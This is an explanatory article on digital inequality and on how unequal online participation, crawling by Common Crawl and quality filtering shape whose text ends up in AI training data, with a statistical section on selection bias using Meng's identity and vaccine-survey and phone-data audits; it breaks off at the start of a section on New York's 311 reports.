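# Digital inequality and who generates the data that trains AI systems

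## How online activity becomes training data

Digital inequality covers all the socially patterned differences in people's internet access, equipment, autonomy, skill, support and use. The older term, digital divide, refers only to the gap between people who have or use the internet and people who do not. In *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'*, DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001) urged researchers to adopt the broader term as more people came online, because a connection alone does little to determine what a person can do with it. Having the internet is also different from using it. In one 2003 American survey, a fifth of the people living in connected households never went online.

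Differentiated use means differences in what people with internet access do online and how well they can do it. The phrase comes from the subtitle of *Digital Inequality*, a chapter by DiMaggio, Hargittai and colleagues (2004). The report version of that chapter, *From Unequal Access to Differentiated Use*, argued that the pressing question was no longer who could get online but what people did, and were able to do, once there. Much of the research ties these differences to socioeconomic status (SES), a person's position by income, education, occupation and wealth. Surveys measure SES directly or ask people to place themselves on a social ladder.

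Digital inequality was at first a concern about who benefits from the internet. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn largely from what people post online, and some people post far more than others. Contributing here means producing content that other people or machines can collect, so someone who reads and watches for hours may contribute nothing.

### What a model does with text

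A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. After each guess, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word the author actually wrote more probable. It repeats this across the training corpus, the collection of text, images or other records from which the model learns. For GPT-6 Astra, which went on the European market in September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

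Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, added up over the whole corpus. Unless the developer reweights the sources, every token counts equally regardless of who wrote it, so an author with a thousand pages has about a thousand times as much influence on the model's parameters as an author with one page of the same length.

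After pretraining, which gives the model its stock of language and facts, developers use far less data to teach it to act like an assistant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first show the model requests paired with good answers, and then pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better.

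### From a web page to a corpus

The first way online activity becomes training data is through publishing on the open web. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, has to reach the page. Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit, has run a crawler since 2008 and gives its archive away free, which is why many training corpora start there. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80 percent of the tokens in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from Common Crawl. OpenAI still lists Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra, alongside its own crawler, GPTBot. According to Common Crawl, its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages.

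Common Crawl copies only a small part of the web, so the choice of pages matters. Baack, who interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in 2023, found that since 2017 the choice has depended almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a score based on links between domains. A domain earns one point for every domain that links to it directly, half a point for each one two links away, a third for each one three links away, and so on. The crawler favours domains with high scores and copies more pages from them. It has a monthly quota but no fixed minimum score. Because links come from existing websites, people who have websites in effect decide which other sites the crawler favours.

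Crawlers also miss pages for other reasons. A site's owner can turn them away with a file called robots.txt. Facebook and other big social platforms did so long ago, and the New York Times and many other publishers have followed. Common Crawl uses servers in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. It also visits pages less often over time if they seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). OpenAI does not design its own crawler, GPTBot, to get past paywalls or into password-protected pages, and Anthropic (2026) describes a similar limit for the crawlers that collect data for its model Claude Opus 5.

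The collected documents then go through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that determines which ones stay. Developers commonly discard most of a raw crawl this way, much of it spam, menus and duplicates. They then add sources that they consider inherently good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found the same few sources in model after model: Wikipedia, collections of books, and web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted at least three times. OpenAI also used these sources to train GPT-3's filter to distinguish them from ordinary Common Crawl pages, so the filter was more likely to keep a page if it resembled an encyclopedia article, a book or a page that Reddit users had upvoted.

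Developers described their training corpora in more detail a few years ago than they do now. Today the main public account is a summary that EU law requires from every company providing a general-purpose model, using a template described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information among them. OpenAI's summary lists the kinds of sources the company used but not how much of the corpus came from each. Outsiders who want to know whose text is in a current commercial model therefore have to infer it from corpora they can inspect.

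### Two neighbours

Two hypothetical neighbours, Ines and Colin, know equally well how to repair a bicycle. Ines shares a phone with her mother and brother. Colin has his own laptop and writes a blog.

Ines goes online when nobody else needs the phone. DiMaggio and Hargittai count having to compete for time online as a limit on a user's autonomy, one of their five dimensions of digital inequality. She mostly watches and reads. When a cousin asks how to straighten a wheel, she explains it very well, but in a voice message, which web crawlers don't reach. If she wrote the explanation as a public Facebook post instead, Common Crawl couldn't copy it, because Facebook blocks its crawler. If she made a small web page, nobody with a website would know to link to it, so Common Crawl might leave it out of its quota month after month. If the crawler did reach the page, it would collect a few lines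 typed with a thumb, half in one language and half in another, which a filter may well discard as junk.

The crawl can miss Colin's posts too. The company that hosts his blog may block crawlers without his noticing, and the crawler returns to his older posts less and less often because they never change. But he has written so many posts that others can still be collected, and a cycling club links to him. When somebody shares his guide to gears on Reddit and a few strangers upvote it, the guide gets into one of the favoured sources without going through the crawl. The finished corpus contains several of Colin's articles and nothing by Ines, though nobody compared what the two of them know about bicycles.

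For a single person the steps multiply:

P(in the corpus) = P(online) × P(publishes, if online) × P(crawler copies it, if published) × P(filter keeps it, if copied)

The digital divide is a gap in the first factor. Differentiated use affects the second factor and also the later ones, because where and how people publish affects whether their writing is crawled and whether it passes the filter. Modest gaps in the same direction compound into a large one, while gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. Even a good survey of who is online is therefore not enough to establish who is in the corpus.

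### Conversations and paid work

Ines can also contribute training data by using a chatbot. If she asks one how to free a rusted chain, the provider may keep her question, the answer and any rating she gives it, and use them in later training. This second route avoids most of the obstacles in the first, because she needs only the product and not a website, links or readers. OpenAI states in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. The records can still obscure who produced them, since three people sharing one phone may look to the provider like a single user.

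A company that owns a social network can also train AI on its users' activity. Meta trains on publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook, so its data may include the wheel-straightening post that Common Crawl could not copy. Someone missing from one company's training data can therefore appear in another's.

Paid work is a third, smaller source of training data. Companies pay people to write model answers, label images, or pick the better of two replies. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to produce examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra. The groups can be tiny. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of judgments about which replies are safer and more helpful. Such groups may have more influence than their size suggests, because their preferences shape how a model answers everyone.

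Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text and images that other models have generated. OpenAI made some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. At most, this passes on what the older models learned from the people in their own training data, so it doesn't add a new way for people's activity to become training data.

### What "representative" means

Training data can only be called unrepresentative with respect to a particular population and characteristic. Under the usual statistical definition, given in the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a sample represents a population if it contains key characteristics in similar proportion. A corpus can meet that definition for gender but not for age. It can also meet it for both and still leave out a group: half its authors might be women and half might be over fifty, as in the population,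 yet none might be women over fifty. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the old hope of a sample that matches the population on everything at once, and point out that such a sample is impossible. Nobody can check every variable, let alone every combination of them.

Whether data are representative depends just as much on the population they are compared with. If that population is everyone alive, it includes people who are offline, and a mostly English web crawl is clearly unrepresentative. If it is English speakers, the amount of English is not a problem, and the age, wealth, origin and dialect of the writers matter instead. If it is the users of one product, conversation data come closest because those users produced them, although heavy users fill more of the log than light ones and people who opt out are missing. This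 last comparison can also mislead, because someone who gave up on a chatbot that understood her badly is no longer in the population, and the data can then match the remaining users very well.

Skrenta (2026), writing for Common Crawl in *Q2 2026 Update*, said that its data set should be representative of the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture". Because the open web is a population of pages, even a perfect sample of it would reproduce every inequality in who publishes. According to the white paper, no one can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown, and nobody knows how big the web is or what is in it. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that he becomes less confident in his understanding of the web every year.

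Chasalow and Levy explain that in modern sampling, people can have different chances of being selected as long as those chances are known. Pollsters can then correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be selected. A web crawl doesn't provide these chances for people. Nobody knows how likely Ines was to be included, and if her chance was zero, weighting can't make up for her absence. This leaves the data open to selection bias, the error that arises when the chance of being recorded is related to the thing being measured. For example, blogs about bicycle repair show how people who blog repair their bicycles, which may differ from how other people do it.

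Developers should not always want training data to represent groups in proportion to their share of the population. A model that explains how to straighten a wheel should draw on people who can do it, whatever their share. But the same model also has to handle questions typed in Ines's dialect, and may be asked what people in her town think about a new road. For those tasks, more text from Colin may not make up for the lack of text from Ines.

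Measuring whose activity is overrepresented or underrepresented in training data requires comparing the people who produced it with a specified population. Gaps may arise in who goes online, who publishes, whose material crawlers can easily find, and whose material passes the filters, and each gap needs its own measurement. An unbalanced corpus does not by itself prove that the finished model serves anyone worse, because a model might perform well for a group after training on only a few examples, and developers can reweight their sources or pay for missing data.

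## The theory of unequal access and differentiated use

### An idea borrowed from the telephone

American officials first measured internet access the way they had measured telephone service. Since the Communications Act of 1934, federal policy had aimed at universal service, meaning an affordable telephone for everyone, and officials usually judged its success by the share of households that had one. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was responsible for that goal, took on the internet as well. As DiMaggio and colleagues recount, its first study of the subject, *Falling Through the Net* (1995), counted households, divided them into "haves" and "have-nots", and gave every figure separately for rural, urban and central-city areas. The separate rural figures reflected telephone policy, for which rural homes had been a costly problem. The agency later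 added race, income, education and age, and began reporting on individuals in 1999.

Dividing people into haves and have-nots works for a good that is much the same for everyone who has it. DiMaggio and Hargittai argued that even the telephone fit this description only in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Before then, some subscribers shared a party line and could not talk privately. The internet fit this description even less, because what people could do with it depended so much on their equipment and know-how.

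"Access" at first meant having the means to connect, but researchers later applied the word to actual use. DiMaggio and colleagues complained that this conflated opportunity with choice. If a survey counts only use, researchers cannot distinguish people who have no connection from those who have one but no interest in using it. Resources largely determine who can connect, while demand determines how much people use a connection they have. For example, young adults were less likely than people aged 25 to 54 to have the internet at home, but in connected homes teenagers spent more time online than adults did.

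Even the size of the divide depended on the definition. DiMaggio and colleagues compared groups with the odds ratio:

r = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the share of the advantaged group with access and p₂ the share of the other group, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. In 2001, 83.4 percent of American college graduates and 54.6 percent of high-school graduates used the internet at any location, which gives a ratio of 4.17. For a high-speed connection at home, the shares were 16.7 and 9.5 percent, and the ratio was 1.90. The income gap, by contrast, was slightly larger for high-speed access at home than for use at any location, with ratios of 3.48 and 3.22 between families earning over $67,500 and families earning $20,000 to $30,000.

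### Five inequalities among people online

DiMaggio and Hargittai proposed their five dimensions in 2001 largely as hypotheses. By the 2004 chapter there was some evidence, much of it from the General Social Survey, which interviews a random sample of American adults in their homes. In *New Social Survey Perspectives on the Digital Divide*, Robinson, DiMaggio and Hargittai (2003) used the survey's 2000 and 2002 rounds, and other surveys where those had gaps, to check how far each dimension varied with education.

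Technical means, the first dimension, covers hardware, software and connections. A slow connection or an old browser shuts a user out of some sites and makes being online less rewarding, so the user goes online less and learns less. DiMaggio and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which broadband users searched more widely, did more kinds of things online and more often produced their own web content than people on slow connections, even after the analysts adjusted for experience and demographic differences. But people who already do a lot online have the most reason to pay for broadband, so the fast connection may be a result of their habits. Having broadband was not closely tied to education. Among people already online, Robinson and colleagues found that only households with incomes above $75,000 stood out for having it.

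Autonomy is the freedom to choose when, where and for what purpose to go online. DiMaggio and Hargittai expected people with little autonomy to get less practice and less benefit, and they expected higher-ranking employees to have more of it. In 2001, 63 percent of large American employers monitored their workers' internet connections. A survey from 2000 only partly fits the expectation about rank. Less educated workers more often said that their employer watched their use "very closely", but close to half of workers, regardless of education, said that nobody monitored them.

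Skill includes knowing procedures for everyday tasks such as searching, general background such as the logic of combining search terms, how the web is organized, and enough technical detail to fix what breaks. Surveys measure skill badly because people's ratings of their own skill predict their performance poorly, so Hargittai observed people directly.

For *Second-Level Digital Divide*, Hargittai (2002) gave search tasks to a random sample of 54 internet users from the suburban towns of Mercer County, New Jersey. They came to a university office in 2001, where they all had the same fast connection and could choose a PC or a Mac with a familiar browser. Hargittai asked them to find local cultural events, music to listen to, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art by children. She sat behind them and recorded the screen, giving no hints and setting no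 time limit.

Half of the participants, 27 people, completed all five tasks, taking between 2.5 and 30 minutes in total. Almost everyone found the music and the tax forms, but only 61 percent found a site comparing the candidates. People in their twenties spent about 8 minutes on average, while people in their fifties spent 19. Men and women did not differ significantly.

Skill did not rise consistently with education. People with graduate degrees averaged 12 minutes, college graduates 18, and people without a degree 10. Excluding students from the group without a degree raised its average to 13 minutes, still faster than the college graduates, but left only eight people, who were younger on average. Forty of the 54 participants had at least a college degree, and the sample excluded the poorest neighbourhoods of Trenton, the county's main city. The experiment shows that skill varies enormously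 among people using identical equipment, but it provides little evidence about whether skill follows SES. DiMaggio and colleagues report that when Hargittai extended the work to a hundred users, skill was only modestly related to demographic characteristics and more strongly related to autonomy and weekly hours online. *The Digital Divide and What To Do About It* (Hargittai, 2003) mentions that only one of those hundred people ever used the browser's Find function to look for a word on a page.

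The theory includes social support to explain why most beginners improve. Without it, the theory would predict that skilled users pull ahead, because success brings more practice, while beginners become frustrated by failure and give up. DiMaggio and Hargittai suspected that beginners keep going with help from paid staff such as librarians, from friends and relatives who can solve a problem, or from someone who merely commiserates. In the General Social Survey, 75 percent of college graduates who asked others for software advice could turn to a co-worker, compared with 54 percent of high-school graduates. College graduates had no such advantage in getting help from family, so the gap in support came mostly from the kinds of places people worked.

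### What people do online

The fifth dimension, purpose, produced the clearest evidence. DiMaggio and Hargittai distinguished recreation from "capital-enhancing" uses such as learning a skill or following the news, which might improve someone's economic or political position. In the 2000 General Social Survey, education, income and vocabulary scores all had strong effects on capital-enhancing uses, and much weaker or negative effects on recreational ones. A Swiss study found a similar split by education. DiMaggio and colleagues thought jobs and civic life mattered more than fun for public policy and research on inequality, though they did not consider recreation worthless.

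Robinson and colleagues analysed survey responses on how often people had visited each of 21 kinds of site in the past 30 days. The correlation between education and visit frequency, on a scale from −1 to 1, was .31 for sites related to work, .19 for government information and .17 for news, but −.10 for humour and −.24 for games. After adjustment for income, age, race, marital status and gender, college-educated users made about 7.5 more visits a month to nine informational kinds of site combined than high-school-educated users did. The average was 14.7 visits. Total hours on the web hardly varied with education.

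These differences are real but modest. A correlation of .31 means that education accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in visits to work sites. Income mattered less consistently. It predicted a set of practical uses such as home banking and booking travel, but had no significant effect on visits to the nine kinds of informational site once the other characteristics were held constant. Online job searching, a capital-enhancing use, showed the opposite pattern in NTIA's surveys, with poorer and less educated users more likely than wealthy ones to do it. DiMaggio and colleagues wondered whether these users lacked the personal contacts through which people find the better jobs.

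The chapter combined the dimensions into one causal model. In this model, equipment, autonomy, skill and support affect how well a person can use the internet. Using it well is satisfying, which leads to more use and more learning. How much people use the internet, and for what, then affects their education, earnings and political influence. Hardly anyone had tested whether use has these effects. People who used computers at work earned more, but French researchers who followed the same workers over time found that computer use raised pay by only about 2 percent after two or three years. Employers had tended to give computers to workers who were already their best paid.

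### Why gaps might outlast access

DiMaggio and colleagues expected inequality among users because of a general pattern they called the differentiation principle. When a valued good is scarce, it often comes in one basic form. As it spreads, it divides into better and worse versions, and privileged people move to the versions that bring larger rewards. "Whatever the baseline is, there always are new forms of differentiation," DiMaggio told Tomlinson in *Rethinking the digital divide*. Their model case is schooling. Once nearly everyone could attend high school, more middle- and upper-class children went to college, and once college became common, which college they attended mattered more.

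The principle is hard to refute when stated that broadly, because a researcher who sees one gap close can always look for another. It becomes testable when researchers name the better version in advance, then check whether privileged people move to it and benefit from doing so.

The knowledge-gap hypothesis, which Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien published in 1970, holds that people of high socioeconomic status gain more from any new source of information because they hear of it sooner, can afford it while it is new, and have the schooling to absorb it. Each new source should therefore widen the gap in what people know. Robinson and colleagues recall an early case from 1947, when campaigners spent six months using every available medium to teach the residents of Cincinnati about the United Nations. The share of residents familiar with it did not change, though those who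 already knew about it learned more. Decades later, the television programme *Sesame Street* taught middle-class children more than it taught the working-class children it was meant to help.

Later tests had more mixed results. A 1997 review of more than twenty studies that followed knowledge over time found that gaps often widened when media attention peaked and narrowed as coverage declined. Public health campaigns on prominent medical issues tended to increase inequality in knowledge at first and eventually reduce it. Some evidence suggests that gaps shrink when information is easy to find and people badly want it. DiMaggio and colleagues saw that the internet could therefore widen or narrow gaps. A small, lively forum where nobody can tell who went to college might help everyone in it learn fast, provided that people of all backgrounds join.

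### The rival expectation

Others expected the gap to close mostly on its own. The policy analyst Benjamin Compaine argued in 2000 that market forces and existing government programmes were already bringing everyone online, as they had with the telephone, and that new laws were unnecessary. Andrew Leigh and Robert Atkinson explained in 2001 why the gap can widen before it narrows. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. If poorer people follow the same curve a few years behind richer people, the gap widens while adoption among the richer group rises steeply and narrows once it levels off.

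There is also a structural argument for convergence, which DiMaggio and Hargittai took from the sociologist Peter Blau. The first users tend to be privileged in every respect, but few people are. As use spreads, it reaches people with one advantage and several disadvantages, such as a Hispanic office worker in a rural area who learns to use the internet at work and then helps relatives who have no office job.

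Early figures supported both sides. The American gender gap in internet use had nearly disappeared by 2001, but Americans with little education and low incomes were still less likely to be online that year than the best educated and richest had been in 1994. Leigh and Atkinson had expected 90 percent of households to be online by 2003, but growth stalled. DiMaggio and colleagues thought the telephone and cable television were worrying precedents, because a service with a monthly bill spreads more slowly and less completely than a product people buy once. People can also lose a service, and about a tenth of the General Social Survey respondents who used the internet in spring 2000 no longer did eighteen months later.

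Whether a gap in internet use appears to be narrowing or widening can depend on how it is measured. According to Hargittai, the share of Hispanic Americans online rose from 5.6 percent in 1994 to 31.4 percent in 2001, while the share of other Americans rose from 13.3 to 56.9 percent. The Hispanic share grew faster, more than fivefold compared with just over fourfold, but the difference between the two shares widened from under 8 percentage points to about 25. The odds ratio, which measures the same disparity whether one counts the people online or the people offline, rose slightly, from about 2.6 to 2.9.

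The lag in access was temporary if every group's curve eventually flattens at the same height. But even if Compaine were entirely right about access, that would not refute the argument about differentiated use, and DiMaggio and Hargittai themselves expected access gaps to shrink. Less privileged people may use the internet differently because they are new to it or because of their circumstances. In the early surveys, college graduates had been online for 5.6 years on average and high-school graduates for 4.3, and Robinson and colleagues left open how much of the education gap this difference in experience explained. A good test would follow the same people for years, using the same measures of skill and purpose. Gaps caused by inexperience should fade as people spend more years online, while gaps caused by circumstances should remain among users with equally long experience.

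Some later evidence suggests that skill gaps persist, but it doesn't settle the question. In 2006 Hargittai surveyed first-year students at a Chicago university who were similar in age, schooling and access. Tomlinson writes that those with better educated parents still reported more skill, though the students rated themselves, and Hargittai's own experiment had given reason to distrust self-ratings. *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, by Hargittai, Piper and Morris, found considerable variation in know-how among older Americans already online. A single survey like this shows that being online does not make people equally skilled, but it can't show whether the gaps are shrinking.

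### Levels, a stack and the place of production

Researchers gradually arranged these ideas into levels. The first level is the digital divide itself. Hargittai's 2002 title called differences in online skill the second-level divide, and others extended the term to differences in use. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, added a level for tangible outcomes, meaning what people get offline from having been online. They concluded that the internet remained more beneficial for people of higher social status because of what those people achieved with it, not how extensively they used it. This returned the field to the question of benefits, the last stage of the 2004 causal model. *Determinants of Internet skills, use and outcomes*, a systematic review of research on the second and third levels, reports inconsistent terminology and terms with little theory behind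 them.

None of the three levels has a separate category for people who make content for others to read. Hargittai discussed these people in her 2003 chapter. Anyone with the know-how could put up a web page, but she distinguished content that is merely available from content that people can easily reach. Search engines indexed only part of the web, and in one analysis of almost a billion queries, users looked no further than the first screen of results 85 percent of the time. Companies could pay experts to move their pages up the list, while an individual with a better page often could not. Hargittai was concerned with human readers, but crawlers that favour well-linked domains create a similar problem for these individuals.

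The "digital inequality stack", introduced in 2020, treats production as a separate layer of digital inequality. It is modelled on the software stack, in which a program depends on the operating system and network beneath it. Connections, devices and software are at the bottom, with skills, use, and production and programming above them. Gaps in a lower layer often carry over into higher ones, but closing them does not guarantee equality above. The production layer is broad enough to include both posting on social media and designing AI systems. The stack describes inequality in production but does not predict how large it is.

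### From benefits to data

DiMaggio and colleagues asked what people get from using the internet, and made no claim about the data this use produces for training AI systems. They came closest when they urged researchers to study users through clickstream data, detailed records of the sites that individuals visit, and warned that it would be hard to tell when several people were using one account. Later authors inferred unequal training data from unequal benefits, and some of the five dimensions support that inference better than others.

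The evidence is strongest for technical means, because broadband users in the 2002 survey produced web content more often, whatever the cause. Skill probably matters too, because people who doubt that they can make a web page, or make one well, are likely to publish less. Tomlinson reports that in follow-up work by Hargittai and a colleague, the gender gap in web skill, "real or perceived", made women less likely to share creative content online. Hargittai had found no significant gender difference in actual ability on search tasks, so confidence may affect who contributes even when ability is equal.

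Autonomy should matter too, because someone who shares a phone, like Ines, or whose employer monitors them has less time and privacy for writing. But the 2004 evidence on autonomy covered monitoring and places of access, not publishing. The theory predicts only an indirect effect of social support, in which people with knowledgeable friends become more skilled and then perhaps publish more.

Purpose is the dimension with the best evidence about use, but it gives the least certain prediction about data. Most of the capital-enhancing activities in the surveys consist of looking things up, which adds no text to the web, while a hobbyist who argues about trains on a public forum may add a great deal. In the General Social Survey, going to a chat room or forum to discuss politics had almost no relation to education, with a correlation of −.02. Visiting personal home pages had a correlation of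 −.03, though that question measured reading the pages, not making them. So the finding that educated people use the internet more for work and information does not imply that they write more text online.

On the open web, better equipment and greater skill might lead privileged people to publish more, while their preference for looking things up, which publishes nothing, might limit the difference. The theory gives no way to calculate the balance, and less privileged people could contribute more on some platforms. Looking something up with a chatbot, however, creates text that the provider may keep, so differences in what people use the technology for can directly affect the data.

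## The statistics of unequal participation, checked against known totals

The theory of differentiated use doesn't establish how unequally people contribute. Once someone has measured the inequality, a statistician can calculate how much it biases estimates based on the records. Even a slight correlation between what people think and whether they post can cause more bias than millions of extra records can correct.

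Suppose a city of a million people is considering a new road. Half live north of the river, where 70 percent favour the road, and half live south, where 50 percent do, so true support is 60 percent. Ten percent of northerners and 2 percent of southerners post about the road, once each. Someone who collects every post has 60,000 records, 50,000 from the north and 10,000 from the south. Writers favour the road in 35,000 of the northern posts and 5,000 of the southern ones, so the records show 66.7 percent support.

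Everyone posted truthfully, and the collector captured every post. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 60,000 people would be about 0.4 percentage points, so an analyst who mistook the posts for a random sample would feel sure that support lay between 66.3 and 67.0 percent.

More posts don't help if residents of the two banks keep posting in the same ratio. If posting doubled on both sides, the collector would have 120,000 records, and the figure would still be 66.7 percent. It would be the same even if every northerner and a fifth of southerners posted, which would give the collector records from 600,000 of the million residents.

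### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for this kind of error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average in the records minus the average in the population. The share of the population that appears in the records is f, here 0.06. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's answers differ. For a yes-or-no question it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who would answer yes, here √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.490. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single post would give the right answer. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person appears in the records. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero when people's answers are unrelated to who gets recorded.

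For the city, the formula gives 0.0344 × 3.958 × 0.490 = 0.0667, which is the error of 6.7 points. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of an average, so it holds for any set of records in which the recorded answers are true, regardless of why people post.

The correlation cannot get very large when few people appear in the records, so even 0.034 can be substantial. If only supporters of the road had posted, the correlation would still be just 0.21. Random sampling provides a better comparison. In a population of a million, a random sample of any size typically produces a correlation of about 0.001 in either direction. The correlation in the city's posts is 34 times that.

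Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be about as accurate:

effective size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For the city this comes to 54. A random sample of 54 residents would typically give an estimate 6.7 points from the true figure, the same error as the estimate from the 60,000 posts.

If the city had ten million residents with the same habits, the collector would have 600,000 posts. The estimate would still be 66.7 percent and as accurate as one from a random sample of 54, but the apparent margin of error would shrink to about 0.1 percentage points. For a given correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population. Meng sums up this paradox as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng compared a large online survey with the result of the 2016 American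 presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

Size still helps when a sample covers a large share of the population, though that share is hard to judge from the number of records alone. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that a sample of 99 percent of a population has almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased. In the city, the worst possible error at that coverage would be about 0.6 of a point. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1 percent of a population and has a 60 percent response rate with an administrative database covering 80 percent of the population. The database is more accurate unless its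 correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the database covers only 50 percent, that limit falls to about 13 times.

Like representativeness, the correlation depends on the question. If the posts showed who was left-handed, they would probably give a good estimate of the share of left-handed people in the whole city, because handedness has little to do with the river or with posting.

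Researchers can't calculate ρ from the records alone, because the records have no data on people who went unrecorded. Tufekci (2014), in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, calls a related problem the missing denominator: researchers know who clicked or reposted, but rarely who saw the item and did nothing. Hashtags make this worse because people often use them to take sides. In Tufekci's samples of posts with the Egyptian protest hashtag #jan25, about one in 100 was neutral and the rest supported the revolution. To measure the error in data like these, researchers need a total from another source.

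### Vaccine surveys and official counts

The American vaccination campaign of 2021 provided such a total. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled a count of adults who had received a first dose, while several online surveys asked people whether they had. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count.

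| Survey | Typical responses | How it found people | Characteristics used for weighting | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | Age, gender, state, other attributes known to Facebook | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text message and email | Age, sex, education, race, state, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Post, to a sample of addresses | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, party | 4.2 points |

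The two big surveys overestimated vaccination and reported very small margins of error. In April the effective sample size of the Delphi-Facebook survey was below 10. The small Axios-Ipsos survey had much wider margins of error, which included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The surveys differed most in how they found people. Delphi-Facebook could invite only active Facebook users, not the whole adult population. The Census Bureau drew households at random, but only from the 81 percent for which it had a phone number or email address. It invited about a million people, and roughly 75,000 replied. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. About half of the members invited to each wave responded.

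The errors had been only a few points in January, so the two big surveys got the trend wrong as well as the level. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the surveys may have worsened without any change in who answered them. As vaccination depended less on eligibility and more on people's own behaviour, it could become more closely related to willingness to answer a survey. The two surveys also ranked the states poorly in March, when their rank correlations with the CDC's order were 0.31 and 0.26, though these rose to 0.78 and 0.74 by May.

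The CDC's count was also imperfect, but the errors of up to 10 percent that Bradley and colleagues allowed for could not account for gaps of 14 and 17 points. False or confused answers may also contribute to the gaps, so selection may not explain all of them. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC figure, so a small sample does not guarantee accuracy. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared surveys in India with the country's CoWIN vaccination figures and found a similar pattern. A survey that typically had 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700.

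### Phones and voters

Unlike surveys, phones can collect data without their owners' attention, but the data can still depend on who takes part. During the pandemic, American officials and researchers relied heavily on location data from the company SafeGraph, which covered about 47 million devices. The data came from apps whose users had agreed to share their location, but SafeGraph didn't disclose which apps. The company checked the data and concluded that they were "well-sampled across demographic categories", but it had guessed the owners' characteristics from the neighbourhoods where their phones were at night.

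Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, used North Carolina's voter records as an independent count to check SafeGraph's phone data. The records for the 2018 general election list who voted in person on election day, with each voter's age, race and precinct. Coston and colleagues matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places that also appeared in SafeGraph's data. They estimated each building's normal traffic by averaging the phone counts for the days before and after the election, then subtracted this from the election-day count and divided the remainder by the number of voters. The result, which they call coverage, is roughly the share of voters that the phone data picked up.

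Coverage was lower at polling places with more voters over 65 (rank correlation −0.14) and at those with more non-white voters (−0.11). To check that the buildings alone did not explain this, Coston and colleagues repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays. Both correlations were more negative on election day than on any of those weekdays.

These correlations are weak, but they would matter to an official using the data. Coston and colleagues divided the polling places into four groups by age and race and imagined distributing masks according to phone traffic. Places with older and less white voters would receive 13 percent of the masks despite having 21 percent of the voters, while places with younger and whiter voters would receive 33 percent of the masks with 25 percent of the voters. Checking age and race separately can miss part of this disparity. Places with many non-white voters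 tended to have younger voters, so the better coverage of young people partly hid the worse coverage of non-white people.

The findings describe places rather than individuals, so coverage might be low at a polling place with many older voters because they leave their phones at home, or because it is in a rural area with poor reception. The counts were also noisy. Places where SafeGraph registered 20 extra devices had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters. But the study shows that data can follow social patterns even when it is collected automatically and nobody has to write anything.

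### Few problems or few reports

Nobody keeps an independent count of most things people post about. New York City has this problem with its 311 system, through which residents send over 3 million reports a year about issues such as potholes and fallen trees. If a neighbourhood sends few reports, it may have few issues, or its residents may not report the ones they have.

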